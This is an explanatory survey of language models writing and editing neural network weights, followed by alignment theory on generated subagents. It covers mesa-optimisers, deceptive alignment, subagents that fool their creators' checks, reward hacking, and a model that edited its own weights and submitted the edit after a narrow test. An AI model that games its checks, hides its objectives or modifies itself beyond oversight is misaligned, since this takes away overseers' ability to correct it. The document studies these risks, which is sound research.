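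The created agent may also be short-lived. TFLOW removes its weight change after each answer, and vSFT replaces its adapter after every failed attempt. An error in one of these adapters disappears with it, although the generator may repeat it. Skill adapters can last much longer because the software can store and reuse them. Zhao and colleagues' running average also carries part of each accepted adapter into later tasks.

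Finally, these generators learn mainly from text and recorded runs, not from the reward earned by the agents they create. They therefore have less opportunity to discover ways to exploit a flawed reward, but they can pick up a demonstrator's bad habits if those habits don't prevent success. vSFT combines imitation with selection for success. Its hypernetwork imitates only successful runs, and at test time the loop tries up to ten adapters and stops at the first that passes the environment's success check. This amounts to a small search for weights that pass the check, regardless of what else they make the agent do.

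## Can a language model write another network's weights by reasoning about them?

A frontier language model can write a small network's weights by reasoning about them, at least when it could also write a short computer program that solves the task. The evidence begins with *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post that Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and three collaborators published on 2 November 2026. Its main subject was GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model from OpenAI. vSFT and TFLOW each needed a hypernetwork trained to output weights, but Astra is a general-purpose model that produced weights as it produces any other text. Takehi and colleagues also had Astra identify what existing networks do and repair faulty ones. They released their prompts, logs and edited networks, as Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich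 přetrénování* reported, and other researchers began checking the results within days.

### A Breakout player in a single reply

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Takehi and colleagues used a miniature version on a ten-by-ten grid. They gave Astra the rules, the game's source code and the architecture of a network with two hidden layers of 32 units. Astra had to output all 20,486 weights in one reply. It had no tools, so it could not run code, train the network or watch it play.

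Astra's network scored 517 on Breakout, according to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Alan Turing Institute in London. The MIT group trained networks with the same wiring for 500 million steps with PPO, and the best of several attempts scored 25. That baseline is probably weak, because Goworek and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a well-tuned PPO agent reached about 679 on the same game, although its set-up and scoring may differ. Astra's network plays Breakout well, but outscoring the MIT group's trained networks doesn't establish that writing weights works better than training them.

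Goworek and colleagues began repeating the experiment the day after the post appeared. They also tried two other games from the same collection:

| Game | Astra's score, MIT | Astra's score, Turing Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517 | 514, 550 and 307 |
| Asterix | 53 | 66 on average |
| Seaquest | 53 | 26 |

The MIT group ran most of its conditions only once, so the Seaquest gap may be ordinary variation between attempts.

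Astra might have remembered a Breakout network from its training data. To test this, Goworek and colleagues made two new versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one with the board upside down. The network for the standard game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on them. When Astra wrote new networks for these versions, they averaged 515 on both, which suggests that it works from the game's code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also wrote two networks that scored about 450 on the swapped game, but in five of nine runs it used its whole output allowance on reasoning before writing any weights.

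### A program in the form of weights

Astra's Breakout network looks very different from a trained one. Only 815 of its weights are nonzero, and it uses six of the 32 units in its first layer. Two of those units track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle toward that column, and nothing in the network responds to the bricks.

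Many of the weights are in the hundreds, which makes units act as switches. Suppose the cart should move forward one metre if it is short of the 3-metre mark and back one metre if it is past it. A common type of unit applies the function tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. If x is the cart's position in metres, tanh(3 − x) gives only about 0.1 at 2.9 metres, far below the 1 that the rule requires. With tanh(1000(3 − x)), the output is 1 at 2.9 metres and −1 at 3.1. The unit now acts as an if-statement, and anyone who knows the rule can write down its weights, −1000 and 3000, without training.

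Goworek and colleagues checked this account by having two models translate the Breakout network back into Python. Claude Opus 5.5 and a separate session of Astra each received the weights and the game's specification, and were told not to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. They also matched the design Astra had described when it wrote the network.

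If the models first design a program and then convert it into weights, a model could be good at the first step and bad at the second. Goworek and colleagues tested this by asking for the same policy as a Python program:

| Model and game | Score of its program | Score of its networks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Breakout | 580 | About 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Asterix | 301 | About 15 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro, Breakout | 439 | 19 to 68 |
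| Qwen3.8-27B, Breakout | 129 | Below 5 on average |

Astra's networks scored between half and two-thirds as high as its programs. It therefore improves on these models mostly in converting programs into networks. Every model still did better with ordinary code, which raises the question of why anyone would want the network.

Networks are most useful for tasks that nobody can reduce to a few rules, such as recognising handwriting. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that classifies handwritten digits, again in one reply and without any images. Its three attempts averaged 49.6% accuracy. Guessing would give about 10%, so Astra converted a general idea of what digits look like into working weights. But a network of the same size reached 96.7% after training, and comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gave 82%. This was one task with three attempts, but the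 result fits the idea that Astra writes good weights where it can first write a good program.

### Reading a network's purpose from its weights

Takehi and colleagues also showed Astra the weights of networks that had learned to play Pong, Pac-Man, Breakout or Freeway, and asked it which game each network played. Each network had about 17,000 weights. In the replication, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both named the right game in all 12 trials. When Goworek and colleagues shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models did no better than chance, so the correct answers depended on how the weights were arranged.

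However, the prompt helped a good deal by labelling the inputs for the agent, the moving objects, the rewards and the obstacles, as Ahmed (2026) points out in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. Each weight in the first layer therefore belonged to a known kind of object in a known square. If no object ever appears in a square during training, the weights for that input stay small, so the first layer is close to a map of the game. Sean Goedecke drew this map with a few lines of code in a blog post that Goworek and colleagues cite, and the row where Breakout's paddle moves is easy to see.

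Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games outside the original experiment. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the agent walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that normally does nothing. Astra found all nine holes and named the game in each of three runs, but it incorrectly described the agent as catching moles by stepping on them. In another, the agent was an asteroid falling toward a spaceship that fired at it. Astra correctly described an agent descending past moving hazards to a target at the bottom, but it called the game Frogger every time and never identified the hazards as shots from the ship.

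Ahmed tested Claude Opus 5.5, without tools or class labels, on image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. The model recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, but it also answered "CIFAR-10" for networks trained on pictures of fast food. It mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of CIFAR-10's animals. When Ahmed changed the order of a CIFAR-10 network's outputs, the model still grouped the four vehicle outputs together, but it named them by the usual order, so it labelled the aeroplane output "bird".

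In one impressive calculation, the model correctly worked out from a network's internal statistics that training had stopped after about three updates. Ahmed concludes that the model combines accurate local arithmetic with memories of famous datasets and does not trace the whole computation. His results limit what anyone should infer from a correct answer, but they do not refute the MIT experiments, because he tested only one model, mostly once per condition, and did not test Astra.

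### Repairing a model that could not stop

Astra also repaired existing networks. According to Ahmed's summary, it fixed a failing control policy in one experiment by changing 3.5% of the policy's weights. The result that attracted the most attention involved Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 800 million weights that often repeated the same piece of reasoning until it ran out of space. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, according to the Russian article *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026).

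Astra had more help than with Breakout, because it could analyse Qwen's weights in Python and study Qwen's answers to practice problems. It traced the loops to one direction in Qwen's hidden states. It then changed 131,072 weights in layers 15 and 19, or 0.016% of the total, to remove that direction from what the two layers add to the hidden state. Inc. Russia reported that the successful session took about 20.3 hours.

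Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, give a general formula for this kind of edit:

W′ = W − αuuᵀW

W is the layer's output matrix, u is a unit vector, and α is the fraction of the output along u to remove. Suppose the layer's output is (3, 4), u is (1, 0) and α is 0.5. The edit halves the part of the output along u and leaves the rest unchanged, so the new output is (1.5, 4). If that part was keeping the model in a loop, the loop should weaken while other behaviour stays mostly the same.

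The results on three tests were:

| Test of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 21% | 62.3% |

Qwen could apparently already solve these problems but often failed to stop, so Astra probably helped it finish its answers rather than taught it mathematics. The share of MATH-500 answers that ran out of space fell from 93% to 33.1%, which means about 60 more answers in every 100 finished. Correct answers rose by only about 40 in 100, so the additional finished answers are more than enough to explain the gain. Qwen also got better at following instructions, even though Astra had worked only on mathematics, which supports the same explanation. Goworek and colleagues cite an analysis by Curtis Pyke, who found that the gain shrinks sharply under other sampling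 settings, which control how the model chooses its words.

Takehi and colleagues tried the same approach on Gemma 3 270M, a smaller model that rarely gets stuck in loops. Astra did not significantly improve Gemma's mathematics. Gemma's errors were ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra, with no single local cause that a small edit could remove.

Later work suggests that edits can do somewhat more than remove faults. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave four frontier models a few worked examples of a task and had them edit a weaker model so that it could do the task with only a new input in its prompt. In most runs, the frontier models measured how the examples shifted the weaker model's hidden states and wrote that shift into its weights. The edited models matched the accuracy of low-rank adapters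 trained on the same examples, but did worse when the wording changed. When unfinished runs were counted, one of the four editors did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The edit makes permanent a response that the examples already produced in the weaker model, so it isn't clear evidence of a new ability.

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) are more pessimistic about editing language models. Their benchmark, *WeightBench*, has 42 tasks that involve reading, fixing, writing and compressing networks, and recognising when an edit is impossible. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 overall. They found that frontier models could write working control policies without running them, but could not yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. A model that can't tell the difference may keep changing a network that no edit can fix.

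### Objections to the MIT claims

The MIT post describes models as "natively" reading and writing weights. Matthew Honnibal objected that this description covers very different experiments. Only three used raw weights alone. Every experiment on a language model gave Astra access to Python, and the Qwen experiment also let it run the model. An editor that can test its changes may succeed through trial and error without understanding much. Andreas Maier argued that writing a network from scratch amounts to compiling a hand-designed program. Goworek and colleagues recount both objections and agree that the post contained too much hype. Their comparison of programs and networks supports Maier's argument.

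Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, called the paper cool but saw it as evidence that Astra is surprisingly capable of "old school mechanistic interpretability research". On this view, Astra is doing what human researchers do when they analyze a network, and has no special sense for weights. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University similarly said that Astra's abilities probably emerged only because its training data included earlier experiments by people.

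These objections are mostly about what to call the ability, and Goworek and colleagues reply that it doesn't have to be superhuman to be useful, because interpretability research involves a lot of repetitive inspection that a merely competent model could take over. They are more sceptical about the hope, or fear, that weight editing will lead to runaway self-improvement. The MIT group had not tested this, the edited models were thousands of times smaller than Astra, and running a frontier model as an editor may cost more than training a small model from scratch.

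### A model that edits itself

Fan and colleagues tested a modest version of self-improvement later in November. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights and its graded answers to mathematics practice problems. In each session it could run code up to 200 times and run itself up to 20 times, either to read its hidden states or to compare its edited and unedited versions on the same problems. The software blocked gradients and optimisers. It also provided a ready-made function for the direction-removing edit above, so the model did not have to invent it.

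In the main series of eight sessions, the software tested each finished edit once on practice problems that the model couldn't otherwise use. The model saw the result and decided whether to submit the edit. It submitted in three sessions and withdrew in five. Fan and colleagues evaluated the submitted edits on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each. The best edit, from the eighth session, raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%, and the edit from the second session raised it by 4.0 percentage points. Both gains are far too large to be due to chance.

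The best edit added 0.5 to one type of constant throughout the network, which helps set how quickly certain layers forget earlier text. Afterwards, fewer answers ran out of tokens. As with the smaller Qwen model, much of the gain seems to come from finishing more answers. In an earlier session with a tighter token limit, 80.5% of the model's answers ran out of tokens, but 96% of those it completed were correct.

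Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, and a newly submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the edits did not build on one another. Fan and colleagues write that the model "keeps getting better" over the sessions, but three unrelated edits would come out in rising order by chance one time in six. The series is therefore evidence that the model can sometimes find a useful edit, not that it can improve itself repeatedly.

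In a second kind of task, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with strong random noise, which cut the copy's accuracy to zero. The undamaged model, acting as the repairer, compared the largest and typical weights in each output matrix, found one with a weight 1,397 times the median, and capped the extreme values. Accuracy recovered to 33%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. On six sets of image problems not used in making the repair, the repaired copy regained 83% of the original accuracy.

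This is more like a healthy twin treating a sick one than like the patient treating itself that Fan and colleagues describe. Noise at less than a third of that strength did not break the model, so any noise strong enough to make the task worthwhile was also conspicuous.

They ran smaller models from the same family through both tasks:

| Model size | Editing its own weights | Repairing a damaged copy |
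|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Made no edit | Made no edit |
| 4 billion | Withdrew its edits, which had cut accuracy to zero in its own tests | Stayed at 0% |
| 9 billion | Submitted an edit that cut accuracy from 47.5% to 0% | Stayed at 0% |
| 27 billion, earlier sessions | Withdrew its first edit; a second session raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3% | Rose from 0% to 33% |

The 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter models mostly added random noise to their weights. The 9-billion model tested its edits only on problems it already failed, so its tests could not detect a loss of accuracy. Fan and colleagues conclude that self-rewriting emerges with scale. The repair task supports this better than self-editing does, because the largest model's successful self-editing sessions used a shorter token limit, which left time for more tests. At the limit that all four sizes shared, the largest model withdrew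 its edit, so no model improved itself. Fan and colleagues also report only one session per task for each smaller size.

Fan and colleagues nevertheless see this as a path toward recursive self-improvement, in which each improved model works on the next. They ask that every new version a model makes of itself be evaluated for safety as well as performance, and that a person confirm it before it is used. In their own sessions, the model decided to submit after a test of only mathematics.

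### Weight-space programming compared with a hypernetwork

A hypernetwork must be trained by gradient descent before it can generate useful weights. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) uses this requirement to distinguish weight-space programming from Schmidhuber's fast weight programmers. In weight-space programming, a language model writes the weights without gradient training for that task, and the network it writes receives no gradient training either.

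It is less certain whether Astra was trained for this task. Goworek and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra all divide text into tokens the same way, which suggests that the ability came from further training of one base model. They suspect reinforcement learning on coding tasks, but say that OpenAI may also have trained Astra on problems like these. In either case, Astra can work from an ordinary description of a new game, whereas GoGePo needs a new generator for each environment. Astra is slower, however, because it has to reason at length about every network, while a trained hypernetwork outputs weights in one pass.

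Astra can also explain its weights, which no hypernetwork in the earlier experiments could do. The two translations into Python confirmed its explanation of the Breakout network. But an explanation can be wrong even when the edit works. While repairing its damaged copy, Qwen3.5-27B wrote that the corruption was "systematic across nearly all layers", when only one matrix was damaged, and it changed 19 healthy matrices as well. When Fan and colleagues applied only its change to the damaged matrix, accuracy rose to 55%, compared with 33% when all its changes were applied. The model's explanation was specific enough for them to test and correct, but reading it alone would not have revealed the mistake.

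The third difference is what pushes the weights toward a high score. GoGePo's generator learns from returns, so a flawed reward can misdirect it, as Hopper's bonus did. Astra received no returns while it wrote the Breakout network. That removes one route to a policy that games its reward, although a model that reads the scoring rule could still design such a policy deliberately. It also means that if Astra misread the rules, nothing would correct the error before it entered the weights, and the first evidence of it would be the policy's behaviour. In Fan and colleagues' sessions, scores again influence the weights, but without gradients, because the model tries several edits and keeps one that raises its test results.

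The Breakout experiment matches Kwiatkowski's sketch in part, because Astra wrote every weight of a policy that then played alone. But Astra did not learn from experience, since it received the game's source code and never played. The self-editing sessions do start from experience, namely the model's own failures, but they produce a new version of the same model rather than a helper with a narrower job.

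## When does a generated network have a goal of its own?

A policy can steer reliably toward a place without representing that place as a goal. The cart's two weights take it to the 3-metre mark, but its policy doesn't consider alternative moves or score their results. A strict definition of having a goal requires a network to search among options for the one that best meets an objective. By that definition, the small control policies that GoGePo and HyperZero generate probably have no goals. Networks that plan, or that keep learning after they are created, are more likely to have them. The difference matters because a planner can find new ways to bring about the wrong result, whereas a fixed rule can only repeat its mistake.

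### Subgoals, pointers and search

*Embedded Agency* gives three reasons why an agent might contain parts that work against each other.

- **Subgoals.** An agent that wants to save the world might create a subagent that only makes money. The subagent could then suggest plans that seem only to make money but would destroy the world to make more of it.
- **Pointers.** A subagent with a smaller problem to solve can't carry the whole main goal around, so the creator judges it by some stand-in. It wants the subagent to do X, but may reward it for convincing the creator that it is doing X.
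- **Search.** When an agent can't break a problem down any further, it has to rely on trial and error. A successful candidate may pursue an objective of its own, which only has to help with the main one in the cases that the search checked. A search for a good pizza maker, for example, might find one that enjoys kneading dough.

The suggestion that explicitly created subagents may be the easier case applies only if the creator already knows how to delegate its goals reliably. Astra's Breakout network comes closest to meeting this condition, because Astra wrote the weights to carry out a program it had designed.

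A hypernetwork is further from explicit delegation, because gradient descent searched for the hypernetwork's own weights. vSFT's retries add a second search. An agent that uses a learned generator may therefore create a subagent on purpose but still rely on search to determine what the subagent does.

### When one part outgrows another

A design is robust to relative scale if it doesn't depend on its parts being about equally powerful. *Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018) gives the example of a system in which one part suggests plans and another looks for problems in them. If the suggester becomes much more capable than the checker, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

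GoGePo similarly pairs a generator with an evaluator. The generator learns from the evaluator's predictions, so it could become better at finding policies that the evaluator overrates than the evaluator is at rating them. Running the new policies corrects the evaluator, but a creator would lack this correction if it couldn't run its subagent first or couldn't recognise a bad result.

One commenter on *Robustness to Scale* was ambivalent about how much this matters, because developers can often measure how capable each part is. The commenter also expected one training update to make little difference to a model's ability. Someone replied that a model trained on both sides of an asymmetric game may improve much faster at one side than at the other.

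In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), Garrabrant called a related scenario "pretty unrealistic". In that scenario, the part of an agent responsible for accurate beliefs becomes too powerful and makes the world more predictable by destroying anything surprising. He thought a system was much more likely to go off in a random direction.

### The mesa-optimiser argument

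Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, developed the point about search into a detailed argument. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it runs no search. Its designer did the optimising. The argument has four premises:

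1. Training is a search through possible weights for a model that scores well on a base objective, such as return. The training algorithm is the base optimiser.
2. On some tasks, a model that runs its own search scores better than one that follows fixed rules. Training may therefore find such a model, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below".
3. Training selects a model for its outputs, not for the objective its search uses. Many objectives can lead to the same outputs on the training tasks.
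4. Once training ends, the model's actions depend on its own objective, even where that objective and the base objective disagree.

A model could skilfully pursue a goal that nobody chose. Suppose an agent in a maze earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. It could learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and only a maze with blue doors or other red objects would show which it had learned.

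For the second premise, Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. The base optimiser has P bits to spend on an environment with N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. Finding a model that can do x bits of searching for itself costs f(x), and the rest is spread over all the situations. Training then favours the x that maximises

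(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and producing a model that can do 10 bits of searching uses 400 of them. With 10 situations, fixed rules get 1,000/10 = 100 bits per situation, while the searching model gets 600/10 + 10 = 70. With 100 situations, fixed rules get 10 bits per situation and the searching model gets 16. The two are equal at 40 situations. This calculation is deliberately crude, but it explains why varied environments should favour search.

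Hubinger and colleagues expect several other conditions to favour learned search. Search can be a compact substitute for a long list of rules, so a training process that favours simple models may produce models that search. A large network has more room for a search algorithm, and memory lets the algorithm build on intermediate results. Tasks that involve predicting people may also help, because people often optimise. Limits on computing time make learned search less likely. So does a search algorithm built in by engineers, because the network then gains less from learning its own. Even when search would improve performance, gradient descent may not find it if a half-finished search algorithm performs badly.

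"Risks from Learned Optimization" also describes a more alarming possibility, deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only to protect a different objective. The model must have an objective that extends across training updates, understand what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end. GoGePo's policies are poor candidates because they are too simple to understand their situation, and because training updates the generator, not the policies that have already run. The generator persists through training, so a far more capable one would fit the conditions better.

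### Search in the generator or in the policy

Hubinger and colleagues mostly had a simple training algorithm in mind as the base optimiser, not an agent that deliberately creates another, though they note that some of their argument also applies to that case. A hypernetwork and the network it generates are both learned systems, and either could be a mesa-optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a similar chain, in which AI services develop other services. A service in the middle could be produced by one search and run another to produce the service below it.

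The cart's hypernetwork doesn't search, because it calculates w and b from a formula. HyPoGen is a less clear case, because its repeated updates resemble gradient descent but it never scores the results. Qwen3.5-27B did search when it edited itself, although part of that search happened in the code it ran and not inside the network.

A generator could have a mismatched objective even if none of its policies performed search. Each policy might be a fixed rule that serves the generator's objective, so someone who inspected only the policy would find no sign of a goal. Conversely, a generator that only follows a formula could output a policy that plans.

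Generating the weights may even make such policies more likely. Hubinger and colleagues note that evolution selects DNA, which determines the brain's structure only indirectly, and suggest that this "information funnel" may favour compact solutions such as search. They say ordinary deep learning has no such funnel because training sets every weight directly. But a hypernetwork like GoGePo's creates one, since it builds each block of weights from a much shorter embedding. This extends their argument to a case they did not discuss, and the funnel would matter only for policies with enough layers or memory to run a search.

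### Four objectives that can come apart

In everyday terms, a generated policy "has the wrong goal" if it does something its designers didn't want. The cart shows how many different objectives that phrase can cover:

| Objective | What determines it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's intention | What the designers want | Take the cart to whichever mark the user requests |
| The generator's training loss | The loss formula and the training cases | Match a teacher's moves when the target is always at 3 metres |
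| The aim the generator has in effect learned | The generator's weights | Build policies that go to the 3-metre mark |
| The aim the policy's behaviour shows | The policy's weights and its environment | Go to the 3-metre mark with a normal motor, and away from it with a reversed one |

Hubinger and colleagues call the gap between the designer's intention and the base objective the outer alignment problem, and the gap between the base objective and a mesa-optimiser's own objective the inner alignment problem. With a generator, the inner problem can arise in two ways. The generator may learn the wrong aim, or it may learn the right one and build a policy that doesn't serve it.

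The last row of the table corresponds to their "behavioural objective", which is what an ideal method for inferring goals from behaviour would recover. Having one is little evidence that a network has a goal of its own, since even a bottle cap has the behavioural objective of acting like a bottle cap. The cart's apparent aim reverses when its motor does because the policy's weights contain only a rule for choosing commands. A planner that could detect the reversed motor would change its commands and still reach the 3-metre mark, which would be much better evidence that reaching the mark was its goal.

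### Four test cases

**A pole-balancing controller.** G.pt's Cartpole policies convert the state of the cart and pole directly into a push. Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* that people use "optimiser" for two things. Selection compares many candidates and keeps the best, as gradient descent does, while control steers a single course of events, as a thermostat does. The pole balancer is a controller. It is reasonable to say that it aims to keep the pole up, but this does not imply that it would look for another method if pushing the cart stopped working.

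Suppose GoGePo is given a command for half the maximum return in InvertedPendulum, which is 500 points, and generates a policy that drops the pole halfway through the episode. The policy can't be trying to stop at 500 points, because only the generator received the command, and the policy observes the cart and pole but not its score. If the reward for each step doubled, the policy would drop the pole at the same moment and collect twice the return. The 500 points are the generator's target, and the policy just moves in a way that happens to produce them.

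**An adapter that adds a skill.** When an adapter adds a skill to a frozen model, the question is whether the two together have a goal of their own. In LatentSkill's household tests, the prompt contains the current task and the adapter supplies the procedure. Any goal the combined agent has could come from the prompt, the frozen model or the adapter. Changing the task but keeping the adapter would help to separate these sources. For example, if the original task was to clean tomatoes and the agent kept doing so when the prompt asked for something else, the adapter would be a likely cause.

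Suppose a creator outputs a policy's starting weights, and the policy then improves them through gradient descent on its reward. The combined system is an optimiser, because it searches through weights with an explicit objective. Engineers built that search, so they can at least read the reward formula. A recurrent network can also learn to adapt through its memory while its weights stay fixed, and then nobody has written down what it is adapting toward. Hubinger and colleagues considered agents of this kind the closest that existing research had come to mesa-optimisers. The meta-learning agents that Beck and colleagues built belong to the same line of work. In both cases, the policy may come to differ from the one its creator made.

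### Other meanings of "subagent"

Software developers now often use "subagent" for something that involves no new weights. Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, define such a subagent as

π⁽ᵏ⁾(·) = π_LLM(m_k ⊕ ·)

Here π_LLM is the language model, m_k is a set of written instructions, and ⊕ joins those instructions to whatever the subagent reads next. The subagent is usually the same model with new instructions and a fresh context (the text it can take into account). It works alone and returns only its final answer to the main agent.

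Piriyakulkij and colleagues used 64 long tasks to compare subagents with a single agent that loaded the instructions into its own context. The subagents did better when the instructions set out a procedure and stated which inputs it needed and what it should return. The single agent did as well or better with the benchmark's original instructions, which rarely included these details.

The arrangement affects alignment as well as performance. The main agent and the subagent normally share all their weights, so any difference in their goals has to come from the instructions or the situation. But the problem of pointers remains, because the main agent sees only the subagent's final answer and may not be able to tell completed work from a convincing report.

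Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimiser" for a whole trained network that runs a search, not for a smaller agent hidden inside it. A subagent in Kwiatkowski's sense is a mesa-optimiser only if it chooses its actions by running a search.

*Hierarchical Agency* uses "subagent" more broadly, for agents that make up a larger agent, as departments make up a company. In practice, it applies the term when treating both the parts and the whole as having beliefs and desires helps to predict their behavior. By that test, a department is a subagent even if nobody created it for a purpose. According to the essay, the field still lacks a good mathematical description of such systems.

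### Do subagents need long-term goals?

Rohin Shah objected that the argument in *Subsystem Alignment* seems to assume that subagents have long-term goals, which then compete. When he writes a post, he explained, he tries to write a good one without repeatedly checking how it serves his overall goals, but he also doesn't perfect every word forever. A subgoal can have a time limit, a restricted set of actions or a preference for normal strategies.

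Many generated policies have limits like these. GoGePo's policies run for one episode and can only move a simulated body, and TFLOW's adapters last for one answer. The surrounding software imposes these limits, which is safer than relying on the policy to have learned them. A preference for normal strategies, however, would have to be in the generated weights, and good scores on ordinary tasks may not show whether it is there.

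Another commenter, nostalgebraist, made a similar point about outputs. One of his models at work only chose which items to show a user, so not much could go wrong even if a superhuman system replaced it. David Manheim replied that a subsystem's goal remains underspecified if its creator can't pass on the full objective, however clever or stupid the subsystem is. These points can both be true, because a narrow output limits the damage from a wrong objective but doesn't correct the objective. That protection is much weaker for a generated agent that can run code than for one that moves a cart.

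*Embedded Agency* considers a stronger version of the proposal, which is to search for good ways to build stairs without creating anything that cares about stairs. It argues that a powerful search may find an agent anyway, because acting as an agent is useful for many objectives. This argument depends on trained networks learning to search.

### Do trained networks learn to search?

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that trained networks mostly don't run an internal search, because searching takes computation and memory that the network could use for a better policy. Search may be a compact way to describe a good policy, but training doesn't favour short descriptions strongly enough to make up for the extra computation and memory. The essay limits its claim to search, and allows that training might select for control or goal-directed behaviour. *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*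 argues that useful superhuman ability requires goal-directedness, because only a system that chooses actions for their outcomes can deal with new obstacles. The two positions are compatible, since Gillen's argument is about very capable systems and goal-directedness need not take the form of a search.

The best evidence that ordinary training can produce a planner comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game from reward, without a built-in planning algorithm or an explicit model of the game. They required evidence that the network formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences and let them influence its actions.

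Bush and colleagues found all three. Simple classifiers could predict from the network's activations where it would later push each box. In some levels, these internal plans first showed an obvious but impossible route, then a longer one that worked. The researchers could also steer the agent's behavior by altering the plans directly.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. The network builds paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and abandons paths that run into obstacles. Erasing the stored information in the 59 channels that hold these paths cut the network's success rate by 57.6%, while erasing it in the other 37 channels cut the rate by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the rate by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just due to the number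 of channels. Strengthening the weights that extend paths let the network solve a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards.

These results support the premise that training can find a network that searches. They also fit the expected conditions, since Sokoban levels vary widely and the network has memory. The network's plans lead to the targets, which is what the game rewards, so the results are not evidence of a mismatched objective. It is debatable whether the network "explicitly represents" an objective in the sense Hubinger and colleagues intended or only has a procedure that connects boxes to targets. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports related evidence that a chess network considers future moves.

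The evidence from language models is more mixed. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between a model's activations containing information about words it has yet to write and the model using that information to choose its next words. The paper found that whether a model used the information depended on its size and design, not just on whether the information was present. This partly supports the doubters, and it means that two frozen models with similar adapters could differ in whether they plan at all.

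All these networks came from ordinary training, so it is not yet known whether a generator would produce a planner. Researchers could look for one with the same methods, which work by reading and altering a network's activations, however it got its weights. The recurrent hypernetwork agents that Beck and colleagues trained on varied tasks would be good to test first, because they have the memory that most generated control policies lack.

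## How can training leave a generated policy with the wrong objective?

A generated policy can end up with the wrong objective whether or not it plans. Much depends on what training rewards, and on whether that reward goes to the generator, the policy or both. Kwiatkowski's sketch leaves open which of these three arrangements is used.

### Who is rewarded?

In the simplest arrangement, the generator learns from the return of the policies it outputs. Its objective is

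J(φ) = E[R(τ)], where τ is an episode run by the policy with weights θ = H_φ(c)

R(τ) is the episode's return, and E is the average over the training requests c and any chance events. Beck and colleagues' recurrent hypernetworks learn this way. On the training episodes, the generator and its policy can't be rewarded for different things, because the same number scores both. But the average covers only the training requests, and a rare request barely affects it. If one episode in a thousand asks the cart to go to the 7-metre mark and the rest ask for 3 metres, a generator that ignores the request and always produces a policy that goes to 3 metres still gets about 99.9% of the available reward.

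Other generators learn from something besides the policy's return. HyperZero, for example, learns to match the actions of expert agents. Even during training, the policy that matches the expert more closely can then earn less. Suppose the cart can start at any whole-metre position from 1 to 10, and the expert always moves it straight to the 3-metre mark. A policy with w = −1 and b = 3.1 is 10 centimetres off every time. Its average squared error is only 0.01, but it never stops on the mark, so it earns nothing. Another policy makes the expert's move everywhere except at position 10, where it is a metre off. Its average squared error is 0.1, yet it reaches the mark within two steps and stays there. Skalse and colleagues call a substitute for the true reward "hackable" if it ranks at least one policy above a better one, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) recounts.

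In the remaining arrangement, the policy keeps learning from a reward of its own after the generator has created it:

θ₀ = H_φ(c), then θ_{k+1} = θ_k + η∇J_own(θ_k)

Here J_own is the policy's expected return under its own reward, and η is the size of each learning step. The creator may have a good reason to choose a different reward for its subagent. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents with limited experience or computing power often collect more of the true reward when they train on a substitute. The cart might learn faster if it earned a point for every metre it moved toward the mark. But unless it also loses a point for every metre it moves away, it will earn more by repeatedly backing off and returning than by stopping at the mark.

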